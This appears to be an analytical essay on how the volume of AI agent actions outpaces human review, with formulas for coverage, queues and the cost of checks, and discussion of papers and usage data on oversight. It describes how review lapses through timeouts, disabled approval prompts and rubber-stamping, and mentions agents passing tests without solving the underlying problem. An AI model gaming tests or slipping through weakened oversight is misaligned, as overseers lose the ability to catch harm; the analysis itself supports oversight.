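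By August 2026, agents used about five times as many tokens on OpenRouter as people did, according to an analysis by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz described in *AI Agents Use 5 Times More LLM Tokens Than Humans* (Mboizi, 2026). Renascence's *AI is becoming AI's biggest customer as agentic token usage jumps 14x* (2026) reports that agents' use had grown 14-fold since overtaking people's, while people's use had grown 2.8-fold. It dates the crossover to February 2025, but this is probably a mistake for February 2026, which PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops* gives as the start of the same 14-fold growth.

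OpenRouter also classifies the access keys that customers use, and its figures fit the later date. Keys labelled as agentic accounted for 8% of tokens in October 2025 and 76% of 790 trillion tokens in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). The 2026 share is about three times all other use combined, compared with five times in the other analysis, so the two analyses probably define agents differently.

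The shift has gone further inside OpenAI. In a study by the company and three universities, its coding agent Codex produced 99.8% of the output tokens that employees used across Codex and ChatGPT, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). Output tokens exclude the text that agents reread, so rereading doesn't inflate the figure. But OpenAI's staff aren't typical users, and an agent writing a long program produces more text than a chatbot answering a question.

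### From tokens to actions

None of these figures is a count of actions. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that a token total mainly measures computing effort, and Google's total includes the AI summaries in its search results, where most users only want an answer. Even for agents, the number of tokens per action varies greatly, mainly because each model call reprocesses the session's history.

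Suppose that every session starts with h tokens of instructions, that each action adds d tokens to the history, and that the agent takes one action per model call. A session of n actions then processes this many input tokens:

n × h + d × n × (n − 1) / 2

The number of tokens used to reprocess a session's history grows with roughly the square of the number of actions. If the instructions take 10,000 tokens and each action adds 1,000, a session of 10 actions processes 145,000 tokens, or 14,500 per action. A session of 111 actions, the average in the coding logs that Baumann and colleagues collected, processes about 7.2 million, or 65,000 per action. The longer session has 11 times as many actions but uses 50 times as many tokens. Agents often shorten or summarise their history, which reduces the difference.

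The range is just as wide for OpenRouter's October total. Agentic keys generated about 600 trillion tokens, and dividing that by three plausible numbers of tokens per action gives very different counts:

| Assumed tokens per action | Situation | Actions in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Short session: 10,000 tokens per model call, two actions per call | 120 billion |
| 26,000 | Epoch AI's typical coding request, one action per call | 23 billion |
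| 129,000 | Late in a long session, one action per call | 4.7 billion |

The highest count is about 26 times the lowest. These counts are illustrations rather than measurements. They assume that every token belongs to a call that leads to an action, but some calls only produce a message to the user.

Leaving out cached tokens removes most of the repeated history, but estimates of the cached share of agents' tokens range from nearly 70% (Renascence) to more than 85% (PPC Land). That leaves about 90 to 180 trillion new tokens in October. At 6,000 new tokens per action, as in Epoch AI's typical request, the count would be about 15 to 30 billion actions. This range is narrower, but the 6,000 is still an assumption, and an agent that opens a long document reads far more new text than one that runs a short command.

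The same uncertainty affects growth rates. If tokens per action stayed the same while agents' token use rose 14-fold, the number of actions also rose 14-fold. If longer sessions raised the average from 14,500 tokens per action to 65,000, the number of actions only tripled. It could also have risen more than 14-fold if agents made more tool calls per request or developers found ways to shorten the history.

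Longer sessions also reduce the effect of cheaper tokens on the number of actions. In the earlier case, token prices fall tenfold but each action uses five times as many tokens, so the price of an action only halves. At an elasticity of 0.5, the number of actions would rise by 41%, while token use would rise sevenfold. A manager who judged the reviewers' workload from the company's token use would greatly overestimate the increase. Counting tool calls in the agents' logs avoids this error.

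## How coverage falls when volume outgrows review capacity

Naito expresses the limit on what a team can review as an inequality:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of items that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time one item takes at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. While the inequality holds, the team can review everything. When it fails and reviewers keep to the required depth, coverage is:

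coverage = C / (V × L)

Suppose ten reviewers each spend six hours a day on checks, and a check takes two minutes. The team has 3,600 minutes a day, enough for 1,800 checks. If the company's agents take 2,000 actions a day, coverage is 90%.

The table shows how coverage falls if the number of actions triples every year while hiring and better tools raise review capacity by 20% a year. The last column gives the time available per action if the team reviews all of them.

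| Year | Actions per day | Two-minute checks per day | Coverage | Time per action at 100% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2,000 | 1,800 | 90% | 108 seconds |
| 1 | 6,000 | 2,160 | 36% | 43 seconds |
| 2 | 18,000 | 2,592 | 14% | 17 seconds |
| 3 | 54,000 | 3,110 | 6% | 7 seconds |

Each year the team does 1.2 times as many checks, but the number of agent actions triples, so coverage drops to 40% of its previous level (1.2 / 3 = 0.4). To stay at 90% coverage in the third year, the company would need 270 reviewers working at the original speed.

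The tripling is an assumption. OpenRouter's token figures are consistent with anything from a tripling of agent actions to a rise of more than 14-fold, but OpenRouter is a fast-growing marketplace, and a typical company may see much less growth. If review capacity grows even more slowly than agent actions, slower growth in actions only delays the shortfall. In Naito's simulations, volume grows by 10% to 27% a year and the time per item by 10% to 40%. Institutions start with at least half their capacity free and add 10% to 20% of their original capacity each year. In the median run, demand exceeds capacity in year five, and by year ten 82% of demand is beyond what reviewers can handle.

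Those ranges are also assumptions, and there is no direct evidence that the time per item is growing. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis. One company's code review records allow a partial test of it.

### Errors that reviewers miss

If p is the share of items that contain an error and d is the chance that review catches one, then:

errors caught = V × p × d

errors missed = V × p × (1 − d)

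Here d is effective coverage, so it falls when reviewers skip items and when they rush. Suppose 1% of the actions in the example are harmful, the team randomly picks which actions to check, and a reviewer detects 80% of the harmful actions they check for two minutes each.

| Year | Harmful actions per day | Caught | Missed | Caught per 1,000 actions taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20 | 14 | 6 | 7.2 |
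| 1 | 60 | 17 | 43 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 180 | 21 | 159 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 540 | 25 | 515 | 0.5 |

The number of missed errors grows about 92-fold in three years, but the company's records show only a 20% annual rise in errors caught, matching the growth in review capacity. Reviewers still find harm in 0.8% of the actions they check. A manager who divides the errors caught by all the actions taken would even see an apparent 16-fold improvement.

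An earlier paper, *The Supervision Paradox* (Naito, 2026), argues that this removes a restraint on volume. Organisations normally slow down when errors hurt them, but an error that nobody notices gives them no reason to. Volume keeps rising until an accident is too large to overlook, and the correction then comes as a shock. The paper also suggests that d falls over time even if reviewers stay attentive, because people who read a lot of AI output come to accept its patterns as normal. The argument is theoretical and probably overstates how often errors go unnoticed, since some that reviewers miss come to light through crashes or customer complaints.

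More accurate agents would lower p, the share of actions that are harmful, but missed errors would still rise unless p fell at least as fast as the number of unreviewed actions grew. *Flow-by-Flow* gives an example in which applications to a review agency triple and better screening halves the error rate, yet harmful approvals still rise by half. In the growth example, p would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 9,000 within three years to hold missed errors at six a day.

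### Waiting times and backlogs

Delays start well before a team runs out of capacity. They depend on utilisation, u, which is the share of reviewers' time that the incoming work takes up, or V × L / C. In the simplest queue, a single reviewer takes actions in the order they arrive. The actions arrive at random moments and the length of a check varies randomly around its average (technically, it follows an exponential distribution). The average wait before a check begins is:

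average wait = u / (1 − u) × average length of a check

At 80% utilisation an action waits, on average, as long as four checks take, and at 95% it waits as long as 19. Waits are much shorter when reviewers share one queue, because an action can go to whoever is free first. The table compares separate and shared queues for two-minute checks.

| Utilisation | Wait, in checks (one reviewer) | Wait (one reviewer) | Wait (ten reviewers sharing a queue) |
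|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 minutes | 1 second |
| 80% | 4 | 8 minutes | 25 seconds |
| 90% | 9 | 18 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 38 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| 99% | 99 | 3.3 hours | 19 minutes |

Sharing a queue shortens waits, but they still climb steeply near full utilisation. A team that plans to keep its reviewers busy 99% of the time has almost no spare capacity when more work arrives than usual.

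Waits also grow when checks vary more in length. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) multiplies the wait by (1 + c²) / 2, where c is the standard deviation of check times divided by their average. In the simple queue above, c is 1, so the wait is unchanged. If every check took the same time, c would be 0 and the wait would halve.

They apply this to work that people could do themselves or give to an AI and then review. In their example, doing a task by hand takes about an hour. Reviewing the AI's version takes half an hour, but 15% of the tasks later come back with an error that takes the same team more than two hours on average to deal with. The AI route needs only 51 minutes of human time per task on average, yet it can make the queue longer. If a task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes for manual work and 42 minutes with AI. The AI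 route has shorter waits only when a team working by hand would be busy more than about 76% of the time.

For an overloaded team, the average matters more than the variation. Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI can bring its queue under control only if review time plus expected rework is less than the time the task takes by hand, however fast the first draft is. That rework would also reduce C in the coverage formula if the reviewers who miss harmful actions later repair the damage themselves.

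Above 100% utilisation, the backlog keeps growing, so the average wait never stabilises. In the original example, 2,000 actions arrive each day and the team checks 1,800, so the backlog grows by 200 a day. After 50 working days, 10,000 actions are waiting and a new one waits more than five days. At the first year's volume of 6,000 a day, the backlog would reach 10,000 within three days.

Few agents can do useful work with a delay of days, so a company in this position has to accept shallower checks, skip some of them, or reduce the number of actions. Skipping checks can be a sensible choice for an individual reviewer. Bartolucci and Vivo model a reviewer who estimates the risk of an error in each draft and checks only those above a threshold:

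threshold = θ / (κ × K)

θ is the cost of the delay that a unit of review time causes to everything else in the queue, κ measures how quickly review reduces errors, and K is the loss from an error that gets through. A busier queue raises θ, so the reviewer checks fewer drafts and spends less time on those that remain. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common and the threshold rises from an 11% chance of error to 33%, although utilisation only goes from 50% to 62%. The reviewer lets through drafts with almost a one-in-three chance of being wrong, just when there are more of them.

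*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) reaches a similar result for systems that handle easy cases automatically and send risky ones to people. The policy that minimises total cost sends fewer cases to people as their backlog grows. It sends more when the AI becomes less reliable, which lengthens the queue. Beyond a certain combination of volume and unreliability, no policy can maintain the safety standard without the queue growing indefinitely. Both papers derive what a cost-minimising manager would do under assumed costs, and neither measures what reviewers do.

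### If every action needs approval

The growth example assumes that agents can act without review. If an organisation instead required a person to approve every action first, coverage would stay at 100% however cheap inference became, but agents would get less done because they could act only as fast as reviewers approved.

The arithmetic in this objection is correct. Making agents wait for approval also prevents an endless backlog, because a waiting agent doesn't propose its next action. If 500 agents each wait on one approval at a time, the queue can never exceed 500.

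But compulsory approval slows the agents severely. The ten reviewers complete five checks a minute in total, so each of the 500 agents gets one action approved every 100 minutes. A session of 111 actions, the average in the coding logs described earlier, would take about 31 working days. In the growth example, compulsory approval would keep coverage at 100% but allow only 36%, 14% and 6% of the intended actions in years one, two and three. The percentages are the same as before, but the remaining actions now don't happen at all. Naito proves more generally that if demand grows at a compound rate and capacity is fixed, the share admitted to review must shrink towards zero to keep the backlog bounded. Naito prefers this outcome in high-risk fields because the institution can see what it is turning away and decide how to ration reviews.

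The throttle works only if the system refuses an action when no reviewer is free. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed design for controlling agents while they run, gives the example of an agent that places purchase orders. Any order of €50,000 or more waits for a manager, and the system denies it if nobody answers within 600 seconds. If it approved unanswered orders instead, they would skip human review most often when reviewers were busiest. In the queue with ten reviewers, about 7% of actions wait longer than 600 seconds at 95% utilisation, and 58% do at 99%. With automatic approval, most actions at 99% utilisation would go ahead unchecked, even though the official policy still required a person's approval.

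Compulsory approval can also fail when every action goes through the queue. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) compares the rate at which agents produce decisions with the rate at which a person can understand them. When agents are much faster and the organisation wants to maintain its output, reviewers still approve each decision but rely on signals such as a passed automated test. The records look the same whether or not the reviewer understood the change. In the growth example, reviewers approving every action this way would have seven seconds for each by year three.

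Romanchuk and Bondar describe this as a sudden change once decisions outpace reviewers by a large enough margin. They offer no data showing that the change is sudden, and review quality could just as well decline gradually. They argue more convincingly that better tools and training can postpone the problem but can't remove it while the number of decisions keeps growing and each one needs a personal signature.

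A company that relies on human review to limit what its agents do has to monitor the quality of approvals as well as their number. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer and, when work exceeds it, slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or bringing in more reviewers. They also recommend tracking how long reviewers spend on each request and how many planted errors they catch, which would show whether a team had started approving requests without reading them.

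Requiring approval before every action runs prevents unreviewed volume from growing, provided that the system refuses actions by default and reviewers have enough time. Where unreviewed volume grows, someone has let actions through, whether by turning off prompts, saving a rule that permanently approves a command, or letting requests pass when they time out.

### Which quantity matters most

In the growth example, how quickly coverage falls depends on how fast volume grows, how fast review capacity grows, and how long each check takes. The table changes one of these at a time and keeps the others fixed.

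| Change | Coverage after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (volume triples, capacity grows 20%, two-minute checks) | 36% | 14% | 6% |
| Volume doubles every year | 54% | 32% | 19% |
| Volume grows 50% a year | 72% | 58% | 46% |
| Capacity grows 50% a year | 45% | 23% | 11% |
| Capacity doubles every year | 60% | 40% | 27% |
| Checks take one minute from the start | 72% | 29% | 12% |
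| Checks take half as long each year | 72% | 58% | 46% |

One-off improvements help little. Cutting the time per check from two minutes to one permanently doubles the number of checks, but coverage then falls at the same rate as before and reaches any given level only about nine months later. Hiring ten more reviewers at the start would have the same effect. Even making checks ten times faster would delay the decline by only two and a half years. Naito finds the same pattern at slower growth. If the workload grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise flat, doubling capacity postpones the shortfall by 2.6 years.

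The growth rates matter far more because their effect compounds. In the formula, slowing the growth of volume has the same effect as a proportionate increase in the growth of capacity, but the two are not equally easy to achieve. If volume doubled each year instead of tripling, coverage would benefit as much as if the company expanded capacity by 80% a year instead of 20%. Without faster checks, that expansion would require the team of ten to grow to 58 in three years.

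Making checks faster every year would also maintain coverage for a while. If the time halves each year, a two-minute check takes 15 seconds after three years and less than four seconds after five. A check counts towards coverage only if the reviewer still catches the harm, and a person is unlikely to do that so quickly for a complicated code change, even with good tools.

The company can also reduce the number of actions that need a check. Requiring review for only one action in 100 would give it about five more years at the growth rates in the example, provided that the other 99 are safe to leave unreviewed. If the company held volume at 2,000 actions a day, its team would reach full coverage in about seven months, even if each check still took as long.

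## Why cheap actions are left unreviewed

People leave agents' actions unchecked partly because reviewers have limited time and partly because review costs money. An organisation that could hire as many reviewers as it wanted would still lose money by having them check most cheap actions.

### When a check pays for itself

Suppose an action has a chance p of causing harm that costs H dollars. A check costs c and detects the harm with probability d. Without the check, the organisation loses p × H on average. With it, the organisation pays c and still loses p × (1 − d) × H from the harms the reviewer misses. The check pays for itself when:

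p × d × H > c

A check that costs 50 cents and detects 80% of harmful actions is worthwhile only if the expected harm from an action exceeds 62.5 cents. If one action in 100 is harmful, the harm has to cost more than $62.50 to justify the check. At one in 1,000, the threshold is $625. Organisations rarely know the probability or cost of harm for a single action, so they have to guess or use an average for that type of action.

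This rule slightly overstates the value of a check, because someone has to redo the work after catching an error. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, include that cost in a model of a worker who can hand a task to AI and then check the result. The worker's gain from checking is:

(1 − p_a) × [(b + l) × p_w − C_w] × φ − C_v

The AI gets the task right with probability p_a and the worker with probability p_w. The worker gains b if the task succeeds and loses l if it fails. Doing the task by hand costs C_w. Checking the AI's work costs C_v and detects an error with probability φ. Catching an error is worth less if redoing the task is expensive or if the worker might also get it wrong.

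Neither formula includes the price of inference, so cheaper inference gives an organisation no reason to stop checking actions it already checks. The share of actions checked falls because the organisation adds new actions that it checks less often.

### Actions worth less than their check

An action worth 20 cents that costs 1 cent to run leaves a gain of 19 cents. Adding a 50-cent check turns that gain into a loss of 31 cents. An organisation that bears all the harm itself will therefore never pay for the check, however dangerous the action is. It will run the action unchecked if the expected harm is below 19 cents, and drop it otherwise.

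Cheaper inference mostly adds unchecked actions. Leaving harm aside, if the cost of an action falls from 8.8 to 0.88 cents, unchecked actions worth between 0.88 and 8.8 cents become worth running, and none of them is worth enough to cover a 50-cent check. Actions that need a check become worth running if they are worth between 50.88 and 58.8 cents. Both ranges are about 8 cents wide, but there are probably many more small jobs than large ones. If the number of possible jobs follows the earlier demand curve with an elasticity of 0.5, and half the jobs at every value need a check, the lower price adds about 75 unchecked actions for every checked one.

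*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) finds a similar cut-off in a model where a client pays a contractor for work done with a language model. A small fixed cost of verification doesn't change the best contract, but a large enough cost makes the work not worth commissioning. The client could save money by checking only some of the time, although a contractor who expects few checks may work less carefully.

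The argument for leaving cheap actions unreviewed is weaker when one check covers many actions. If a reviewer earning $60 an hour spends ten minutes on the result of a 111-action session, the check costs about 9 cents per action. That can be worthwhile even for actions worth 20 cents each, provided the reviewer can tell from the result what went wrong along the way.

Leaving cheap actions unchecked can be the right decision. An organisation that estimates the risk correctly and pays for all the harm skips only checks that cost more than they save. But organisations can easily underestimate the risk, because their records omit the errors that reviewers miss. Suppose 1% of actions of one type cause $100 of harm each. A check that catches 80% of these is worth 80 cents per action, which is more than it costs. An organisation that believes the rate is 0.1% will value the same check at 8 cents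 and skip it. Huang and colleagues likewise find that workers who overestimate the AI's accuracy hand over more work to it than they should.

### When the harm falls on others

An organisation may also judge the risk correctly but pay for little of the harm. Suppose an agent's action has a 0.1% chance of causing $1,000 of harm, such as by leaking other people's data, and the organisation that deployed the agent bears only $10 of it. A perfect check would be worth 1 cent to the organisation and $1 to everyone combined. The table shows the result when the check detects 80% of harm and the action is worth 20 cents and costs 1 cent to run.

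| | For the deployer | For everyone, including the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm without a check | 1 cent | $1.00 |
| Value of the check | 0.8 cents | 80 cents |
| Cost of the check | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| Net value of the action, unchecked | +18 cents | −81 cents |
| Net value of the action, checked | −31 cents | −51 cents |

The deployer runs the action unchecked. Paying for the check would be worthwhile to the deployer only if it bore at least $625 of the $1,000. At its current share, it has reason to pay for only about half a second of a reviewer's time.

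Checking this action would reduce the total loss, but not running it would be better. A checked action with this much risk is worth running only if it brings in more than 71 cents. Liability rules or charges could bring the deployer's costs and benefits closer to those of society as a whole.

The employee who decides whether to check may also bear less of the harm from errors than the employer does. In Huang and colleagues' model, the two attach different values to success and failure. In one illustrative example, a worker of medium speed can make a check that takes 0.8 units of effort and catches 20% of errors. The check is worth 0.56 units to the worker, who therefore skips it, but 1.3 units to the employer, who bears only 0.24 units of the effort. The model produces this result without assuming laziness or misplaced trust.

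Better AI can make this worse. In the same model, a small improvement in the AI can lead a worker who is poor at checking to switch from doing the job by hand to delegating it without checking, even though the AI still makes more mistakes than the worker. The switch is abrupt because workers in the model delegate either everything or nothing. In a version that penalizes delegation more heavily as it increases, the change is more gradual.

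Huang and colleagues show how one might estimate the model's quantities, using data from one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician got all 14 possible findings right in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 cases with AI, and the AI alone did so in 14 cases. The clinician took about a third less time with AI. From this they infer that the clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors, but that estimate depends on a difference of one case, and they present it as an illustration rather than a test.

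Unchecked work can also shift the work of checking onto other people. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) describes how an author structures an argument once, while every reader or reviewer who wants to verify it has to reconstruct the reasoning. If an author saves perhaps an hour by writing carelessly, and each of 200 readers spends an extra ten minutes on the paper as a result, the readers together lose about 33 hours.

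In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) finds that firms won't necessarily check too little once prices adjust. In Pinter's model, agents can divert computing capacity to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. Diversion raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm, and no firm takes its own effect on that risk into account. Pinter's example of agents harming another firm is a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

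Firms can pay for verification that makes diversion less rewarding, such as hidden tests. When they all do so, useful production grows and they compete for the same fixed supply of workers. Wages rise, making useful AI work less profitable than each firm had expected. Firms would therefore buy slightly too much verification if there were no shared risk, but when there is one, they may buy too much or too little, depending on which effect is larger. Pinter finds a clear gain from moving a little money from AI capacity to verification, because agents then divert less while useful output stays about the same.

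The result applies only partly here because Pinter's verification changes what agents try to do, whereas a reviewer stops particular actions. The wage effect also operates across a whole economy. The simpler calculations in the table are a better guide for a single deployer deciding whether to check a risky action.

### The Catalini, Hui and Wu model

Catalini and colleagues extend this problem to every task in an economy. Their model writes the two costs described earlier as formulas:

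cost to automate = complexity / (computing power × knowledge)

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay / experience

Complexity means how much someone would have to measure to do the task well. Knowledge includes public knowledge and a firm's own data. The feedback delay is the time before the outcome shows whether the work was right.

A firm gives a task to an agent if automating it costs less than a person's wage. It can afford to verify the result if doing so costs less than its verification budget, the most it will pay for safety on that task.

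In this example, where all the figures are invented, a change to a login system would take a programmer one hour at $60. Flaws take 20 hours of real use to appear, the reviewers' experience is 10 on an arbitrary scale, and the budget is $20. Verification therefore costs $60 × 20 / 10 = $120. The table shows the task under changing conditions, with each row building on the one before.

| Change | Cost to automate | Cost to verify | What the firm does |
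|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $90 | $120 | A programmer does the work |
| Computing power grows tenfold | $9 | $120 | An agent does it, unverified |
| Better monitoring reveals flaws in 2 hours | $9 | $12 | An agent does it and a person verifies it |
| Reviewers' experience halves | $9 | $24 | An agent does it, unverified |

More computing power alone moved the task from a programmer to an unsupervised agent. This put it in what the paper calls the "Runaway Risk Zone", where tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Faster feedback brought the task back under review, but losing experienced reviewers undid the improvement.

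The model then combines all the tasks into two measures. The verifiable share is the fraction of tasks that agents can do for less than the wage and that people can also afford to verify. The measurability gap is the share that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, agents can do 70 cheaply, people can afford to verify 40, and 35 are in both groups. The verifiable share is 35% and the gap is 30 percentage points. Agents do 35 tasks unverified, five more than the gap, because agents can't yet cheaply do five of the 40 tasks that people can afford to verify. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and use the gap as a rough measure of risk.

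The external cost of unverified work is:

external cost = (1 − alignment) × (1 − verifiable share) × agent labour

Alignment is how closely agents' work follows what people intended. In this formula, the verifiable share covers only the tasks that agents do, so in the example it is 35 out of 70, or 50%. If 10% of agents' work departs from what people intended and agents do 1,000 units of work, the external cost is 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 50 units. The paper describes this cost as work that uses real resources and passes its tests but fails its purpose, such as software with a vulnerability hidden deep in one of its components. In an interview for Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Catalini compares the hidden risk to technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts in software create later.

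In an extension of the model, firms choose their own verification budgets. They spend more if they are liable for more of the harm, and less if their agents are better aligned. They also spend more when they deploy more agents, because they have more to lose, and this extra spending would partly offset the fall in coverage. But as liability approaches zero, the incentive to verify does too. Firms also underspend because one firm's verification produces tools and safety knowledge that help others who didn't pay for them.

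### The supply of future reviewers

Experience lowers the cost of verification, and people gain much of it by doing routine work. Agents are taking over that work. Catalini and colleagues call the result the "Missing Junior Loop", and their simplest version of it is:

yearly change in experience = time on routine work + time on practice − d × experience

Experience settles where gains and losses balance, at (routine work + practice) / d, where d is the share of experience that fades each year. If people spend 40% of their working time on routine tasks and 10% on deliberate practice, and 10% of experience fades each year, experience settles at 5. If automation cuts routine work to 10% of their time, it settles at 2, and each verification costs two and a half times as much at the same wage. To keep experience at 5, people would have to spend 40% of their time practising, for example in simulations.

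At this rate of decline, losing half takes about seven years, so a firm could stop training juniors and notice little difference at first.

The paper's main evidence is a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to replace work, while employment was stable or growing where AI mostly assists them. The paper also cites Beane's study of robotic surgery, in which automation gave trainee surgeons fewer chances to operate, so they had to find irregular ways to learn essential skills.

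These studies support the first half of the argument, that automation can reduce the routine work through which juniors learn. They don't show that senior staff have become worse at checking, or that fewer people will be able to check AI's work in ten years. The comparison with surgical trainees is also imperfect, because they needed to learn to operate rather than to review.

In the equation, time spent steering and verifying agents adds no experience, so a junior programmer who reviews agents' code all day learns no more than one who does no work at all. But people probably learn something from reviewing, though perhaps less than from writing the code themselves. Whether the supply of reviewers shrinks would depend largely on how much less they learn.

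Reviewing also helps automate the reviewer's own job. Each correction an expert makes can become training data for the next model, which makes similar work cheaper to automate. The paper calls this the "Codifier's Curse". An expert who refuses to provide this data gains little if a competitor with similar knowledge provides it.

### How far to trust the model

Catalini and colleagues' model is purely theoretical, and its core version takes wages, budgets and the growth of computing power as given. Its main prediction, that agents' abilities will outgrow people's capacity to verify, follows almost directly from its formulas for the costs of automation and verification. As computing power grows without limit, the cost of automating each task falls towards zero. The cost of verifying it falls only if experience increases faster than wages, or if feedback arrives sooner.

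The formula for the cost to verify counts the entire feedback delay. If one flaw appears after an hour and another after a year, the formula makes the second 8,760 times as costly to verify, even if a reviewer could spot each by reading the code for a minute. The paper's justification is that the reviewer is responsible for the outcome during the delay. That makes sense for an investor whose decision may look wrong years later. But for a 30-second check of an agent's command, most of the cost is the reviewer's time, so the formula could greatly overstate the total.

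The model also uses a single verification budget for all tasks. Under the review-or-skip rule, a check is worth at most p × d × H, which is close to zero for reading a harmless file and could be thousands of dollars for deleting a customer database. A fixed budget would class the file read as dangerous if checking it cost more than the budget allowed. The external cost also leaves out errors that reviewers miss. If reviewers in the earlier example caught 80% of the misaligned work they verified, another 10 units would get through, raising the total from 50 to 60.

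A more basic problem is the paper's rule that machine-measurable checks count as execution. Suppose a team checks 1,000 actions by hand and then writes automated tests that replace 900 of those checks. Most people would say the team can now verify 900 actions without a reviewer. In this model, those 900 checks count as execution, and only the 100 still done by hand count as verification. The claim that human time limits verification is therefore partly true by definition.

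The rule is reasonable because an agent can learn to pass a fixed test without doing what its users wanted. The model also allows for technical progress, since better monitoring shortens the feedback delay. But the rule makes the central claim hard to disprove. Even if automated tests replaced almost all human review and accidents became rare, the remaining human work could still count as the bottleneck under the model.

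*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) makes a more testable prediction, that firms will buy and combine components less readily where verification is expensive. This is because agents reduce the cost of assembling work from separate components more than the cost of defending the result. If verification is expensive only because nobody has invested in evaluation tools, the effect should weaken as the tools improve. Researchers could look for this pattern by comparing fields that have good tests, such as some kinds of programming, to fields where experts have to judge each result.

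Catalini and colleagues also conclude that people will inevitably review only a sample of agents' work, because human verification can't grow in proportion to the number of agents. That follows if the number of actions that need human judgement keeps growing faster than reviewers' capacity, but not if automated tests can settle most of the new actions.

### Could computers take over the checking?

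*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches almost the opposite conclusion about human work. It assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of economically valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power will grow without limit.

Restrepo defines bottleneck work as work that has to expand, or become ever more valuable, for the economy to keep growing. Possible examples are energy production, logistics and decision-making. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it. The arts and hospitality may be examples.

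If only people did one kind of bottleneck work, its value would rise without limit, because computers would keep expanding everything else while the amount of this work stayed fixed. Eventually it would be worth using computers for it, however much computing power it took. All bottleneck work therefore ends up automated, including verifying agents' actions if that is a bottleneck. If verification is supplementary, people may continue to do it, but it won't limit growth.

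Catalini and colleagues reply that adding agents without adding human oversight also adds hidden failures, which use up resources that could have gone to consumption and investment. Restrepo's model has no such failures. In it, a unit of work by a computer is as good as a unit by a person, and any extra effort needed to make the work reliable counts as part of the computing it requires. In effect, Restrepo assumes that enough computing power can produce trustworthy work, while Catalini and colleagues assume that some verification always needs people, and neither paper tests its assumption.

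The two papers also cover different periods. Restrepo describes where the economy ends up, without giving a date, and stresses that work can be technically possible to automate long before anyone finds it worthwhile. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and the world's computing capacity at about 10^21, based on an estimate for early 2023. All the computers of that time would then equal between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. In one version of the transition, workers whose tasks AI can't yet do earn large temporary premiums. If reviewers are among them, human checks could become more expensive for years before computers take them over.

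After that, the price of a check would depend on computing costs. In Restrepo's model, people can't earn more than it would cost to replace their work with computing power. If $5 of computing power could do an hour of a reviewer's work as well, a 50-cent check would cost about 4 cents. Checking the action worth 20 cents would then still leave a gain of about 15 cents. With 80% detection, checks would pay for themselves once the expected harm exceeded about 5 cents, instead of 62.5 cents. Deployers would have reason to check many more actions, but they still wouldn't check the one that would cost them 1 cent and everyone else 99 cents.

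## How much people review now, and how well

If a check often costs more than the action is worth, people should already be leaving many agent actions unchecked. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through its public API. A person appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% looked irreversible.

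### What "a human in the loop" means

Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading the transcripts, so the company had its model Claude label them. For each tool call, Claude read the agent's instructions and the conversation up to that point. It judged whether a person was involved and how complex the goal was, and scored the action's risk and the agent's autonomy from 1 to 10.

Anthropic checked some of the labels by hand. Claude was almost always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. It could make this mistake with an agent that moderates online comments, because the agent reads text by people who have no control over what the agent does. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

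Claude also couldn't see what happened outside the transcript, so it would miss any later review by a customer's staff, and the true level of oversight may be higher. It couldn't tell real actions from tests either, and several of the riskiest groups of actions looked like security evaluations. The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many tool calls.

A person can be in the loop without reviewing each action. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each user prompt set off an average of about 10 actions. Someone who writes every prompt and reads every reply may still not look at any of those actions. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which commands to run. The share of actions that people review is therefore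 probably well below 73%.

People were also less involved in harder work. On the public API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, had human involvement, compared with 67% for complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

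### Prompts that people approve or switch off

Anthropic can track how people's habits change in Claude Code, its own product, because it can link actions there into sessions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, compared with about 9% among more experienced users.

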